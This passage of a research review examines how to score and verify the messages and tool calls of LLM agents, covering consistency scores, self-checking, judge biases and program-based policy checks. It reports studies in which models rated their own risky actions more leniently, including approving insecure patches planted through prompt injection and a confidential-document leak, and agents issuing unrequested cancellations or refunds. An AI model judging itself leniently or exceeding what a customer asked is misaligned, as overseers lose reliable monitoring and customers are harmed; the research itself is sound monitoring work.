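Chen and Mueller used one model to write the answer, the repeated attempts and the verdict. In Huang and Mueller's τ²-bench study, GPT-4.1-mini scored GPT-5's messages, so "consistency" measures whether a smaller model would have written something compatible with the agent's message. A correct message that the smaller model would not have thought of may look inconsistent, and an error that both models tend to make may look sound.

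### A wrong cancellation, scored by hand

The formula's behaviour is easier to see with a tool call. Suppose a customer has two bookings, Q7RX41 to Boston and Q7RX47 to Denver, and asks the agent to cancel the Denver trip. The agent writes a call to cancel Q7RX41, the wrong one. The program collects five new attempts. The weights below are from the paper and the other inputs are invented:

| New attempt | *s* | *r* | 0.8*s* + 0.2*r* |
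|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel Q7RX41 (three attempts) | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 each |
| Cancel Q7RX47 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Ask the customer to confirm the booking | 0.40 | 0 | 0.32 |

The observed consistency is

*O* = (3 × 1.00 + 0.56 + 0.32) / 5 = 0.776.

On self-reflection, the model first answers "correct" and then "I am not sure", so *S* = (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. The score is

*C* = 0.7 × 0.776 + 0.3 × 0.75 ≈ 0.77.

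At the threshold of 0.75 in Cleanlab's tutorial, the program would run the call, and the customer would lose the Boston trip.

The program did not regenerate the message because of the 0.70 in the second row. An inference model trained on ordinary sentences may give two nearly identical calls a low contradiction score, even though one cancels the right trip and the other the wrong one. If the comparison had returned 0, *O* would be 0.664 and *C* would be 0.69, and the program would have regenerated the message.

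The example also shows how hard it is for self-reflection to overrule agreement. If all five attempts match the original, *C* is at least 0.7 whatever verdicts the model gives. It then falls below 0.75 only if both verdicts are "incorrect", because one "incorrect" and one "I am not sure" give 0.775. Under these weights and this threshold, a mistake that the model makes in every attempt will pass unless the model judges it "incorrect" both times.

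### When two different calls are equivalent

A comparison can also make the opposite error and count a difference that doesn't matter. In Cleanlab's tutorial on tool calls, GPT-4.1-mini writes the same callback time as "9:00" in one call and "09:00" in another. If the original call has one form and all five new attempts have the other, no attempt is identical, so *O* is at most 0.8. If the model also answers "I am not sure" to both questions, the leading zero lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.71, which triggers a regeneration.

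A program could put times into a standard format before comparing them, but other equivalences depend on the task. An agent can find a customer's record by email address, or by name and ZIP code, and both calls return the same customer ID. Asking the customer to confirm a booking and looking up the booking's details first are different actions, but both may be reasonable. Lin and colleagues explain that, unlike equivalence between sentences, equivalence between actions depends on their effects in the particular task as well as their meaning.

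TLM compares outputs using natural language inference by default. Other options include character overlap, similarity of numerical representations of the text, and a model that looks for discrepancies. Character overlap takes the least compute but is the least suitable for tool calls, because it treats different values such as Q7RX41 and Q7RX47, which share five of their six characters, as similar. A model that looks for discrepancies should do better in principle, though Cleanlab's documentation gives no accuracy figures for any of these options on tool calls.

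### Tests on whole trajectories

Bouchard and Chauhan ran the broadest comparison of the three families on agents. They tested GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 on four datasets: 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL and the retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Each agent attempted every task once at temperature 0 and three more times at 0.7. They then measured how well the scores predicted whether the run at temperature 0 had succeeded.

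To get a token-probability score for a whole trajectory, the researchers scored each message and combined the scores, for example by taking their average, their minimum, or the first or last value. For ratings, the agent's model read the transcript up to its last action and judged whether the run had succeeded. For agreement, they compared the four runs in several ways. One measure takes two runs and divides the number of different tools that both used by the number that either used. If one run looks up a customer, looks up a booking and cancels it, and another makes the same two lookups and transfers the customer to a person, they share two tools out of four and score 0.5. Most of these measures ignore the arguments passed to the tools, so two runs can agree fully even if one of them cancels the wrong booking.

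| Type of score | Extra work per task | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The model's rating of its own run | One call | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on actions | Three more runs | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Agreement between closing messages | Three more runs and a small comparison model | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Agreement on outcome, according to a judge model | Three more runs and three judge calls | 0.69 | 0.87 |

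The averages favor families with more variants. For each combination of model and dataset, Bouchard and Chauhan used the best variant in the family, which they could identify only after seeing the results. Token probabilities had at least a dozen variants, agreement on actions had four, ratings had two, and agreement between closing messages and agreement on outcome had one each. The judge's 0.69 is therefore a stronger result than it looks next to the 0.71 above it, and the 0.63 for token probabilities is weaker than it looks.

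No family of scores worked everywhere. P(True) reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.85 on BFCL with all five models, but on airline tasks it dropped to 0.23 for Qwen2.5-7B, meaning that failed runs usually had higher scores than successful ones. How well token probabilities predicted success depended heavily on how the researchers combined the messages. With Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the average sequence probability gave 0.73, and the sequence probability of the first message alone gave 0.23. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest length-normalised score in the run was a decent predictor in retail (0.72), but in telecom (0.24) it was worse than flagging conversations at random, so validating it in one domain would not have shown that it was safe to use in the other.

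Most of these figures are imprecise, with 95% intervals that typically extend about 0.10 either side of the estimate, and about 0.17 where a model had fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. The best score was distinguishable from guessing in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, which is good evidence that the scores contain some information. It is mostly unclear which score is best. On airline tasks, for instance, the best agreement measure beat the best rating for all five models, but the difference was clear only for Qwen3.5-9B.

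A much simpler predictor, the number of agent turns, did about as well on the airline tasks. Bouchard and Chauhan predicted failure for longer conversations and got an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.78, depending on the model, while the best rating on those tasks reached 0.70. MiniMax-M3, for example, averaged about 12 turns when it succeeded and 19 when it failed. This is relevant to interpreting Cleanlab's escalation results, because length alone separates many failures from successes on airline tasks. In telecom, however, GPT-4o mini's successful runs were slightly longer than its failures.

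Calibration was also uneven. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the scores into bins and averages the gap between the score and the actual success rate. The error was 0.05 for GPT-4o mini's stated confidence on telecom tasks and 0.56 for MiniMax-M3's P(True) on airline tasks. MiniMax-M3 succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, so scores that were too high can account for at most 0.26 of its error, and most of it must come from scores that were too low. A fixed threshold would have flagged many successful runs.

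The pilot in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* used stronger agents and found weaker signals:

| Agent and domain | Success rate | Log probability | Entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

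The last three columns give the AUROC. The figures in the bottom row mean very little because Kimi K2.5 succeeded on 96.5% of 114 tasks, so its AUROC depends on where only about four failed runs fell in the ranking. Any test of trust scores on a strong agent has this problem.

### From single messages to the outcome

Even if a scorer is perfectly calibrated on single messages, multiplying its scores may not give the chance of a flawless trajectory. Lin and colleagues give a simple example in which an agent takes two steps and a hidden fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, a scorer that gives each step 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. The product of its scores is 0.25, but the trajectory succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the same scores are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still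 0.25, but the trajectory never succeeds.

What matters is how the errors are related, and scores on single steps contain no information about that. For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation *ρ* between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two messages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both are right is the product, 90.3%. Errors compound less when they cluster, so a correlation of 0.5 raises that chance to 92.6%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 95%.

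Lin and colleagues add that the counterexample depends on the definition of a successful step. In their version, a step succeeds if it meets its local goal. One could instead count a step as successful only if the task can still be completed afterwards. A first step that makes failure inevitable would then itself be a failure, so two successful steps couldn't lead to certain failure. But nobody can tell during a conversation whether the task can still be completed. The product rule also assumes that no failed step can be repaired, which isn't true of an agent that tries again after an error message.

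The researchers studied how errors relate in practice using ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based game that supplies an exact label for every step. For both models they tested, a step was more likely to succeed when the earlier steps had succeeded. Beyond the first few steps, the product of the step success rates was lower than the actual share of runs without an error. If customer-service agents behave similarly, multiplying well-calibrated message scores will overstate the risk of long conversations.

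A scorer that ranks messages well may still predict the outcome poorly, because so few messages are mutating actions. It could earn a high AUROC over all messages by separating good lookups from pointless ones, yet miss the one refund that decides the task. A test that averages scores over the trajectory may also make a scorer that reliably flags that refund look mediocre.

### The missing labels

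Cleanlab's pipeline must detect whether a particular message is wrong when the agent writes it. Bouchard and Chauhan's main results and the pilot both test whether scores predict the outcome of a finished trajectory. Huang and Mueller likewise report success and failure by task, so their study doesn't show how many correct messages TLM flagged or how many wrong ones it missed.

Bouchard and Chauhan came closest to the pipeline's situation in a small additional test on airline tasks with GPT-4o mini. They kept each conversation fixed up to a given point, had the model write its next action five more times, and checked how often the new attempts chose the same type of action or the same tool as the original. The best version of this score had an AUROC of 0.59, which is close to guessing, but the test had only 50 tasks and 12 successes, and it ignored the tool's arguments. It also judged the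 score by whether the whole conversation succeeded, so low agreement on a bad message would have counted against the score if the agent later recovered.

Checking message scores against a run's outcome avoids the need to label each message, but it can make an accurate scorer look overconfident. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plans to compute separate confidences for an agent's planning, its choice of tool and its choice of arguments. Separating them would help with tool calls, since a call can have the right function but the wrong booking code. But Mao would check the scores by pooling them over each run and comparing the result with the run's success or failure. If an agent writes 19 good messages and one that makes the run fail, the label "failed" applies to all 20, so a scorer that correctly gave the 19 high scores seems overconfident.

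Some datasets label single steps. ALFWorld does because the game can check each move, and annotators have marked errors turn by turn in recorded runs of coding and research agents. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* still describes benchmarks with turn-level evaluation as scarce. Labels from a game about moving household objects are also a poor substitute for labels on decisions such as whether a customer qualifies for a refund.

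For customer service, τ²-bench could supply some of the labels. Many of its tasks list reference actions, so a program could mark a refund or cancellation as right if it matches one of them. Like the scorer, the program would need to handle equivalent arguments carefully, and someone would first have to remove the faulty answer keys. Human annotators would still need to label lookups and messages to the customer, because these can usually be written in more than one acceptable way.

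## Whether a model can judge its own messages

Most of these scores rely on a model's judgement, so a pipeline's designer has to choose a judge. "Self-checking" can mean any of four arrangements. In the simplest, the program asks the agent's model about a message in the same conversation, right after the model writes it. In the other three, the program copies the conversation and the message into a new request, which it sends to the same model, to a different model of the same family (Huang and Mueller used GPT-4.1-mini to score GPT-5's messages), or to an unrelated model from another developer.

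### In the same conversation

A chat model's input marks each passage as coming from the user or from the assistant, the model itself. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tests whether a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears. In the baseline, the action appears in the user's text in a new conversation. In the "previous turn" format, it appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model writes the action and the rating in one message. Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in the last two formats than in the baseline.

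The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025. In one task, the models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The chance that a failing patch was rated above a working one therefore rose from about 1% in a fresh conversation to 8% and 11% in the other two formats, mostly because the models rated failing patches higher.

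Another task used prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The researchers planted comments asking for insecure code, kept the patches in which the model had complied, and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch when judging its own turn. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 in its own conversation. Such reversals were five to ten times as common in the lenient direction as in the strict one. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* also describes a milder case. Models that were made to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

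Khullar and colleagues varied the number of tokens that Claude Sonnet 4 could spend on reasoning and found no consistent change in the bias. Telling a model who wrote the action also had little effect. In fresh conversations, the researchers told a model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author, and the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias appears when the action is in the model's own turn, especially if the model actually generated it. The cause is unknown, though the researchers suggest that training a model to behave coherently may also make it stand by what it has written.

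The judge should receive the transcript and the proposed message in a new request, as text to assess, because it is less accurate when asked a follow-up question in the agent's own conversation. The follow-up question is easier to program, and it is cheaper because the provider can reuse its earlier computation on the conversation.

The size of the effect in a deployed customer-service agent is uncertain, because Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and did not study conversations with many turns. The baseline of 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a judge that only reads a patch. In an online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, a reader noticed that most models scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and wondered whether the ratings carried much information. The drop from the baseline between formats is better evidence than the baseline itself.

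### Why tests on fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

Developers often test a monitor on a saved set of examples, which is easy and lets them compare versions. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias, because another model or a person usually wrote the examples. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches written by GPT-5 with an AUROC of 0.99, even when the patches appeared in Claude's own turn.

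The error also affects the threshold. Suppose that failing messages in the saved set score about 4 out of 10 and working ones about 9, so the developer flags everything below 7. If the deployed agent gives its own failing messages about 7.5, most of them will pass. A realistic test has the agent write its own messages and scores them in the format that the pipeline will use.

Saved examples can even suggest the opposite bias. Khullar and colleagues report that three of the ten models were more lenient, and seven harsher, when the format attributed to them essays they had not written.

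### In a fresh conversation

Moving the check to a new conversation removes one source of leniency, but it doesn't make the model a good reviewer. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, inserted 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right, was 28.6% for a review in a fresh session, 27.1% for a single review in the original session and 21.7% for a second review in the original session. Only the difference between 28.6% and 21.7% is statistically reliable. Song also excluded one of the three single-review runs because its records could not be verified.

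This small difference is compatible with the larger one Khullar and colleagues found, because Song added the errors afterwards and the model was not judging mistakes it had just made. More worryingly, the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the errors.

Song's fresh reviewer received only the finished work. An agent's verifier also needs the policy, the customer's words and the tool results, so the new request has to include them.

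### Preference for a model's own work

Self-preference is a separate bias in which a judge comparing several answers favours its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) linked it to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Starting a new conversation can't remove this bias, because the writing stays the same.

However, much of the measured effect comes from the judge's uncertainty. A judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which of two answers is better, so it sometimes votes for its own wrong answer by chance. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Votes for the substitute can't be self-preference, so they counted only how much more often the judge voted for its own wrong answer.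 On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout preferred its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.3%, but this was only 6.5 percentage points higher than for the substitutes. Across experiments repeated from four earlier papers, this kind of uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent bias. Some judges still clearly preferred their own answers, including Gemma 2 9B, with a difference of 22.9 points on general instructions.

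Judges may also favour models from their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models graded agents that handled customer complaints, and each gave its largest advantage to its own family. The effect was smallest for GPT-5. *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5's scores, but the ranking of the agents hardly changed. A controlled test in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in any of the three families tested.

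Cleanlab's loop compares two messages from the same agent, so if the judge scored every message from its own model family higher by the same amount, the comparison would not change. With a fixed threshold, the higher scores would let more wrong messages through.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier can be accurate and still contribute little. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure verifier gain, which is the precision of the accepted answers minus the solver's accuracy. Precision here is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the solver is right with probability *a*, and the verifier accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then

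gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*.

Take an agent that is right 80% of the time and two invented verifiers:

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 20% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 86% | 80% |
| Accepted answers that are right | 88.4% | 94.1% |
| Verifier gain | 8.4 points | 14.1 points |

The lenient verifier is right more often, but the strict one is more useful. The gain is an estimate of how much a program could improve accuracy by resampling until the verifier accepts an answer. If the program retries each rejected answer once, and second attempts are as good as first ones, the agent's accuracy would rise from 80% to 87.2% with the lenient verifier and 89.6% with the strict one.

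Lu and colleagues applied this measure to 37 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of puzzles, mathematics and knowledge questions. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when another model from the same family checked them, and largest when a model from a different family did. More accurate solvers did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Across families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions more closely resembled the solver's.

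One explanation is that strong models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for the same model to catch in a second check. The researchers searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) suggests the same explanation for a result with newer models, where reviewing their own drafts had opposite effects for Claude and Codex. Claude Opus 4.7, working at high reasoning effort, may already have caught most of the errors that a second reading could reveal.

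The comparison between families favors strong verifiers, though. When a strong model checks its own work, there are few errors left to remove, but when it checks other families, some of the solvers are weaker and make more errors, which are probably also more obvious. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the mix of solvers. The link with similarity suggests that shared tendencies matter too.

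Evidence on tool calls gives less support for using a verifier from a second supplier. *RubricRefine* (2026) had GPT-4.1 write tool-using programs and revise them before execution, using a verifier that scored them against a rubric. The success rate was 85.2% when GPT-4.1 checked its own programs and 86.1% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, a difference well within the noise. The second figure comes from only three trials, but the results show that a model can benefit from its own checks if it has explicit criteria.

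An unrelated judge doesn't help if it lacks the information that would expose the error. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten recent models review their own and each other's code, half of it correct and half built on a false assumption. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6, rejected 41–58% of the correct code. Every reviewer's acceptance rate for correct code was at most 15 points higher than its rate for wrong code. If a reviewer accepts 55% of correct work and 40% of wrong work, and the agent is right 80% of the time, then less than 85% of the accepted work is correct, and the reviewer rejects almost half of the agent's correct work.

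Changing the judge can also change the direction of the errors. In *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the same calibration method underestimated different kinds of error in different model families, so error rates measured for one judge don't apply to its replacement.

### How agents check themselves in practice

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. The agents attempted 89 tasks three times each. For each run, the researchers found the first complete solution, rebuilt the computer's state at that moment and graded it with the official tests, so that they could compare the agent's own check with the test results.

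The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, there was one 92.7% of the time. But the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct. The agents repaired 49.4% of the errors they detected.

| Agent's model | First solutions that were right | Wrong solutions detected | Passed solutions that were right | Detected errors repaired |
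|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% |
| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 51.5% | 49.4% |

The stronger agents detected a smaller share of their own errors, probably because their remaining errors were harder to see, but they repaired far more of the ones they found. Verifier gain was about 20 points on average and 15 points for GPT-5.5, which is a good result for self-checking. However, these agents could run their programs and inspect the output, while the verifiers in Lu and colleagues' study could only read and reason. Checking a refund before a customer-service pipeline issues it is closer to the situation in Lu and colleagues' study.

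The figures also depend on three language models that labelled where each solution was complete and what the check had found. On 20 human-reviewed runs, these models got all the labels right in 77–87% of cases.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, without giving them outside evidence. The models wrote solutions in numbered steps and judged whether each solution was right. A model that judged its solution wrong named the first faulty step and started again from there, for up to ten rounds. The models flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones.

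Those percentages cover every round, so the results for a pipeline with only one check would probably differ. A right answer that the model accepts is checked only once, but one that it flags may be checked again, so later rounds contain a growing share of the cases that are difficult for the model. On the first check alone, the models flagged 55% of wrong answers and preserved 89% of right ones.

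Models also varied widely around the averages. On the first check, Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 15% of its wrong answers, while GPT-OSS-120B flagged 88% and kept 92% of its right ones. The GPT-OSS models wrote their solutions with their usual hidden reasoning switched off, so some of the checking may have replaced work they would normally do before answering.

Overall, the loop corrected 10.8% of initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of initially right ones wrong. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the agent's first answer is right. Out of a hundred answers, it would fix about five and break two if the agent started at 50% accuracy, but fix about one and break three or four if it started at 90%.

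Samanta and colleagues also tried hiding the solution during part of the check. The model first wrote questions about the facts and calculations its solution relied on, then answered each without seeing the solution, and then compared those answers with the solution. On the first check, this method raised the share of wrong answers flagged from 55% to 59%, with no loss of right answers. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the share rose from 21% to 52%, but the share of right answers preserved fell from 97% to 90%.

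### The case for self-checking

Using the agent's own model to check its messages has practical advantages. The company has only one contract and one service that can fail, and it doesn't send customers' data to another developer. The model can already handle the agent's tools, language and length of conversation. The program also has the full context and can pass it to a fresh copy of the model.

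Judging an answer can also be easier than producing one. Solving a Sudoku requires a search, while checking a finished grid only requires looking at each row, column and box. In Lu and colleagues' study, Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics gave the largest gains. Gains were smaller on questions about specialised facts, because a judge that lacks the relevant fact has no advantage over the solver. Customer service involves both kinds of task. A judge can compare a booking time with a 24-hour limit using only the text it is given, but it needs a tool result to check whether an airline cancelled a flight.

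*VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can catch its own earlier errors. When checking, it can concentrate on one claim instead of the whole task. Disagreement between several attempts can expose a doubtful value, which the model can then check against the source. People can also supply a list of things to examine, including requirements that every attempt missed. Each of these gives the check something the first attempt lacked, whereas a bare question such as "Are you sure?" does not.

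### A weaker scorer for a stronger agent

A scorer doesn't have to be able to do the agent's job. The formula for verifier gain can be rearranged as

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*),

which is positive whenever *t* is greater than *f*. Any scorer that accepts right messages more often than wrong ones therefore adds something, however weak it is.

The benefit shrinks as the agent improves. With the strict verifier from the table, an agent that is right 80% of the time gains 14.1 points, and half of the flagged messages are false alarms. At 95%, the gain is 3.7 points and 83% of the flagged messages are false alarms. Stronger agents also make subtler errors, which a weak scorer is more likely to accept.

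A small model is most likely to help where the evidence is in the conversation and the rule is explicit. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) shows how it can still fail under those conditions. Its verifier model turns the task into a list of requirements and looks for evidence that the agent has met each one. On one task, Luna, the weaker of two verifier models, used the agent's own incorrect calculation as evidence and approved the result with a score of 0.9998. The stronger model, Terra, relied only on facts it could observe and declined to give a verdict. On a correct solution to the same task, Luna reported a failure and Terra approved it.

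A similar scorer in a shop might confirm a refund by checking it against the total the agent quoted instead of the order record. The pipeline can reduce that risk by telling the scorer which sources count as evidence. A larger model would not remove the risk. On another task, both Luna and Terra approved a faulty database repair because they checked it against the agent's own repaired copy.

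## Checks done by program code

A shop can confirm the amount of a refund without a model by using a few lines of code to compare the tool call with the order record. The code returns the same result every time, however convincingly the agent writes, but it can test only conditions that a person or a model has written down in advance.

### From valid format to policy

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) uses a refund to show what a program can check. `issue_refund` must be a real tool, and the call must include an order number and an amount of the right types. The order number must come from the customer or an earlier tool result, because otherwise the model may have made it up. The shop's preconditions must also hold, such as that the returned item has arrived and that the refund doesn't exceed the order's total.

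In one example, an agent looks up order 4821, reads the return policy and tries to refund $127. The call has a valid format and the order exists, but the return status on record is "not shipped" and the rule requires "received", so the program blocks the call. The agent then asks for confirmation of the return.

The format check uses the tool's schema, a description of the arguments it accepts. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a typical check, which skips any call with missing fields, wrong types or values outside a fixed list, and reports the faults so that the call can be repaired. Some providers can enforce the schema while the model is writing. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* documents a setting that limits the model to tokens that fit the schema. This ensures that a passenger count is written as the number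 2 rather than the word "two", although the count itself may still be wrong.

Checks against records have to use current records. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that looks up a user's free time early in a conversation and schedules a meeting much later. The program should require a fresh lookup before it allows the booking.

### What the customer wanted

Suppose a customer has returned a jacket and asked to exchange it for a larger size. The return has arrived, the amount is right and the card is on file, so a refund would pass every check even though she didn't ask for one. A rule that requires her confirmation may not prevent this. If the agent asked "Shall I process that for you?" and she said yes, a program that looks for a yes will allow the refund.

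A tool call can be correctly formatted and still be wrong, such as an extra cancellation the customer didn't want. Such errors are common. *Think Before You Act* (2026) turned an airline's policy into yes-or-no questions about each mutating action. Of 101 wrong calls in the study, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the policy and not the customer's request. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), an unchecked agent running on Qwen3-235B made at least one mutating call outside the reference solution in 54 of 100 airline runs. The only fault was extra calls in 35 of those runs and wrong arguments in nine.

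Code that checks tool calls also doesn't cover policy rules about what the agent says. *LEANGUARD* (2026) translated τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, but included only what a program can enforce on tools, which came to 45 rules for 43 tools. Such a program could have stopped GPT-4o mini from cancelling the basic economy booking, but not from promising the customer $208.

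### StateMirror, step by step

A coding agent's environment consists largely of files and installed packages, which a program can inspect directly. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) first measured how often coding agents make false assumptions about this environment. They examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, and confirmed that 9,595 of 120,801 calls (7.9%) were faulty. About 43% of the faults concerned files and folders, and 42% Python modules and the names defined in them. The runs come from a dataset published in 2024, so they reflect older models.

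StateMirror, their detector, handles each action in four steps:

1. **Normalise.** It converts shell commands and editor commands into a common record that contains the working folder, the arguments and any Python code. If a command runs a script, StateMirror reads the script too.
2. **Extract.** It parses the record and lists the conditions that the action assumes. Reading a file, for example, requires the file to exist, while creating one usually requires only the folder.
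3. **Probe.** It tests each condition in the live environment without changing anything. If the test is inconclusive, the condition passes.
4. **Report.** It returns a warning for each condition that is false, describing the mismatch.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to import `textual.src`, which assumes that the package `textual` contains a module called `src`. In the repository, the package is actually stored at `src/textual`. Python would fail to find the module, but checking the folders reveals the mistake before anything runs.

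A package can also exist without containing the name that the agent tries to import. StateMirror extracts two conditions from the line `from dvc import DVC`: that Python can import `dvc`, and that `dvc` provides the name `DVC`. The first condition holds, but the second fails because the package's `__init__.py` file neither defines `DVC` nor imports it from another module. StateMirror reports the missing name, and the agent can look up the right one.

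### How well it works

Shan and colleagues tested the StateMirror detector on 2,508 labelled actions from four coding agents, of which 1,401 were faulty. It flagged 1,011 of the faulty actions and 64 of the others, for a precision of 0.940 and an F1 score of 0.817. The best of three model judges, Qwen3.7 Plus, had an F1 score of 0.604. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds per action, compared with 17.73 seconds for Qwen3.7 Plus.

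Because 56% of the test actions were faulty, a program that flagged every action would have had an F1 score of about 0.72, higher than any judge's. The judges also worked from a summary of the repository and could not look anything up, so the comparison mainly shows the value of inspecting the environment. A model that could open the files might do much better, though it would still be far slower.

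StateMirror missed 390 faulty actions. About three quarters of these misses arose before the probe, usually because the extraction step did not recognise a condition hidden in a command-line option or an argument to a library function. Many of the 64 false alarms involved files that did not exist yet but that the action or an earlier step would have created.

After a warning, agents repaired 95 of 100 sampled calls without seeing any result of running them, and 45 of 46 in live runs. In a larger comparison on 79 tasks, the first replacement removed the reported fault in 73 of 78 cases. The check saved time and tokens, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks both with and without the warnings.

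This makes sense because a call that imports a missing module fails anyway, with a Python error that names the module, and the agent can then correct the call. StateMirror gives much the same information a little earlier. Newer models may also need it less. With Qwen3.8, StateMirror issued only 50 warnings in 3,829 actions, and 46 of the 50 flagged actions failed when they ran.

### Turning a policy into rules

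A wrong refund raises no error, so a policy check can prevent damage that the agent would not otherwise notice. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model converted written policies into rules for a program to enforce. For example, it turned "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the reservation is in basic economy. The program takes its facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, so the agent's claim that the customer has agreed has no effect.

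With Gemma 4 26B as the agent, 66.3% of mutating calls on τ²-bench's airline tasks broke the policy, according to a separate set of handwritten rules. The compiled rules reduced this to 2.6%. The 66.3% figure assumes that the customer must confirm every change individually, and it falls to 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several announced changes. With the compiled rules in place, the agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, because the program refused 226 attempts.

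Code is better suited than a language model to checking dates and sums. To audit the handwritten rules, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge a sample of the same calls. The model and the rules disagreed 77 times, and the transcripts showed that the model was wrong in 30 of those cases. For example, it judged that four bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline, and it approved six miscalculated baggage charges.

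The model that wrote the rules made mistakes as well. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. One extracted rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate customers, so the agent could never have called any tool. Structural faults of this kind affected 37% of the candidate rules for airline and 13% for retail. Yu and colleagues' compiler repaired or removed the faulty rules by comparing them with the list of tools and their arguments, without using a model.

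Other faults show up only when a rule is applied to real conversations. A telecom policy requires agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on sending requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. When the researchers replayed the rule on recordings of successful runs, it blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

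### Whether agents can write their own checks

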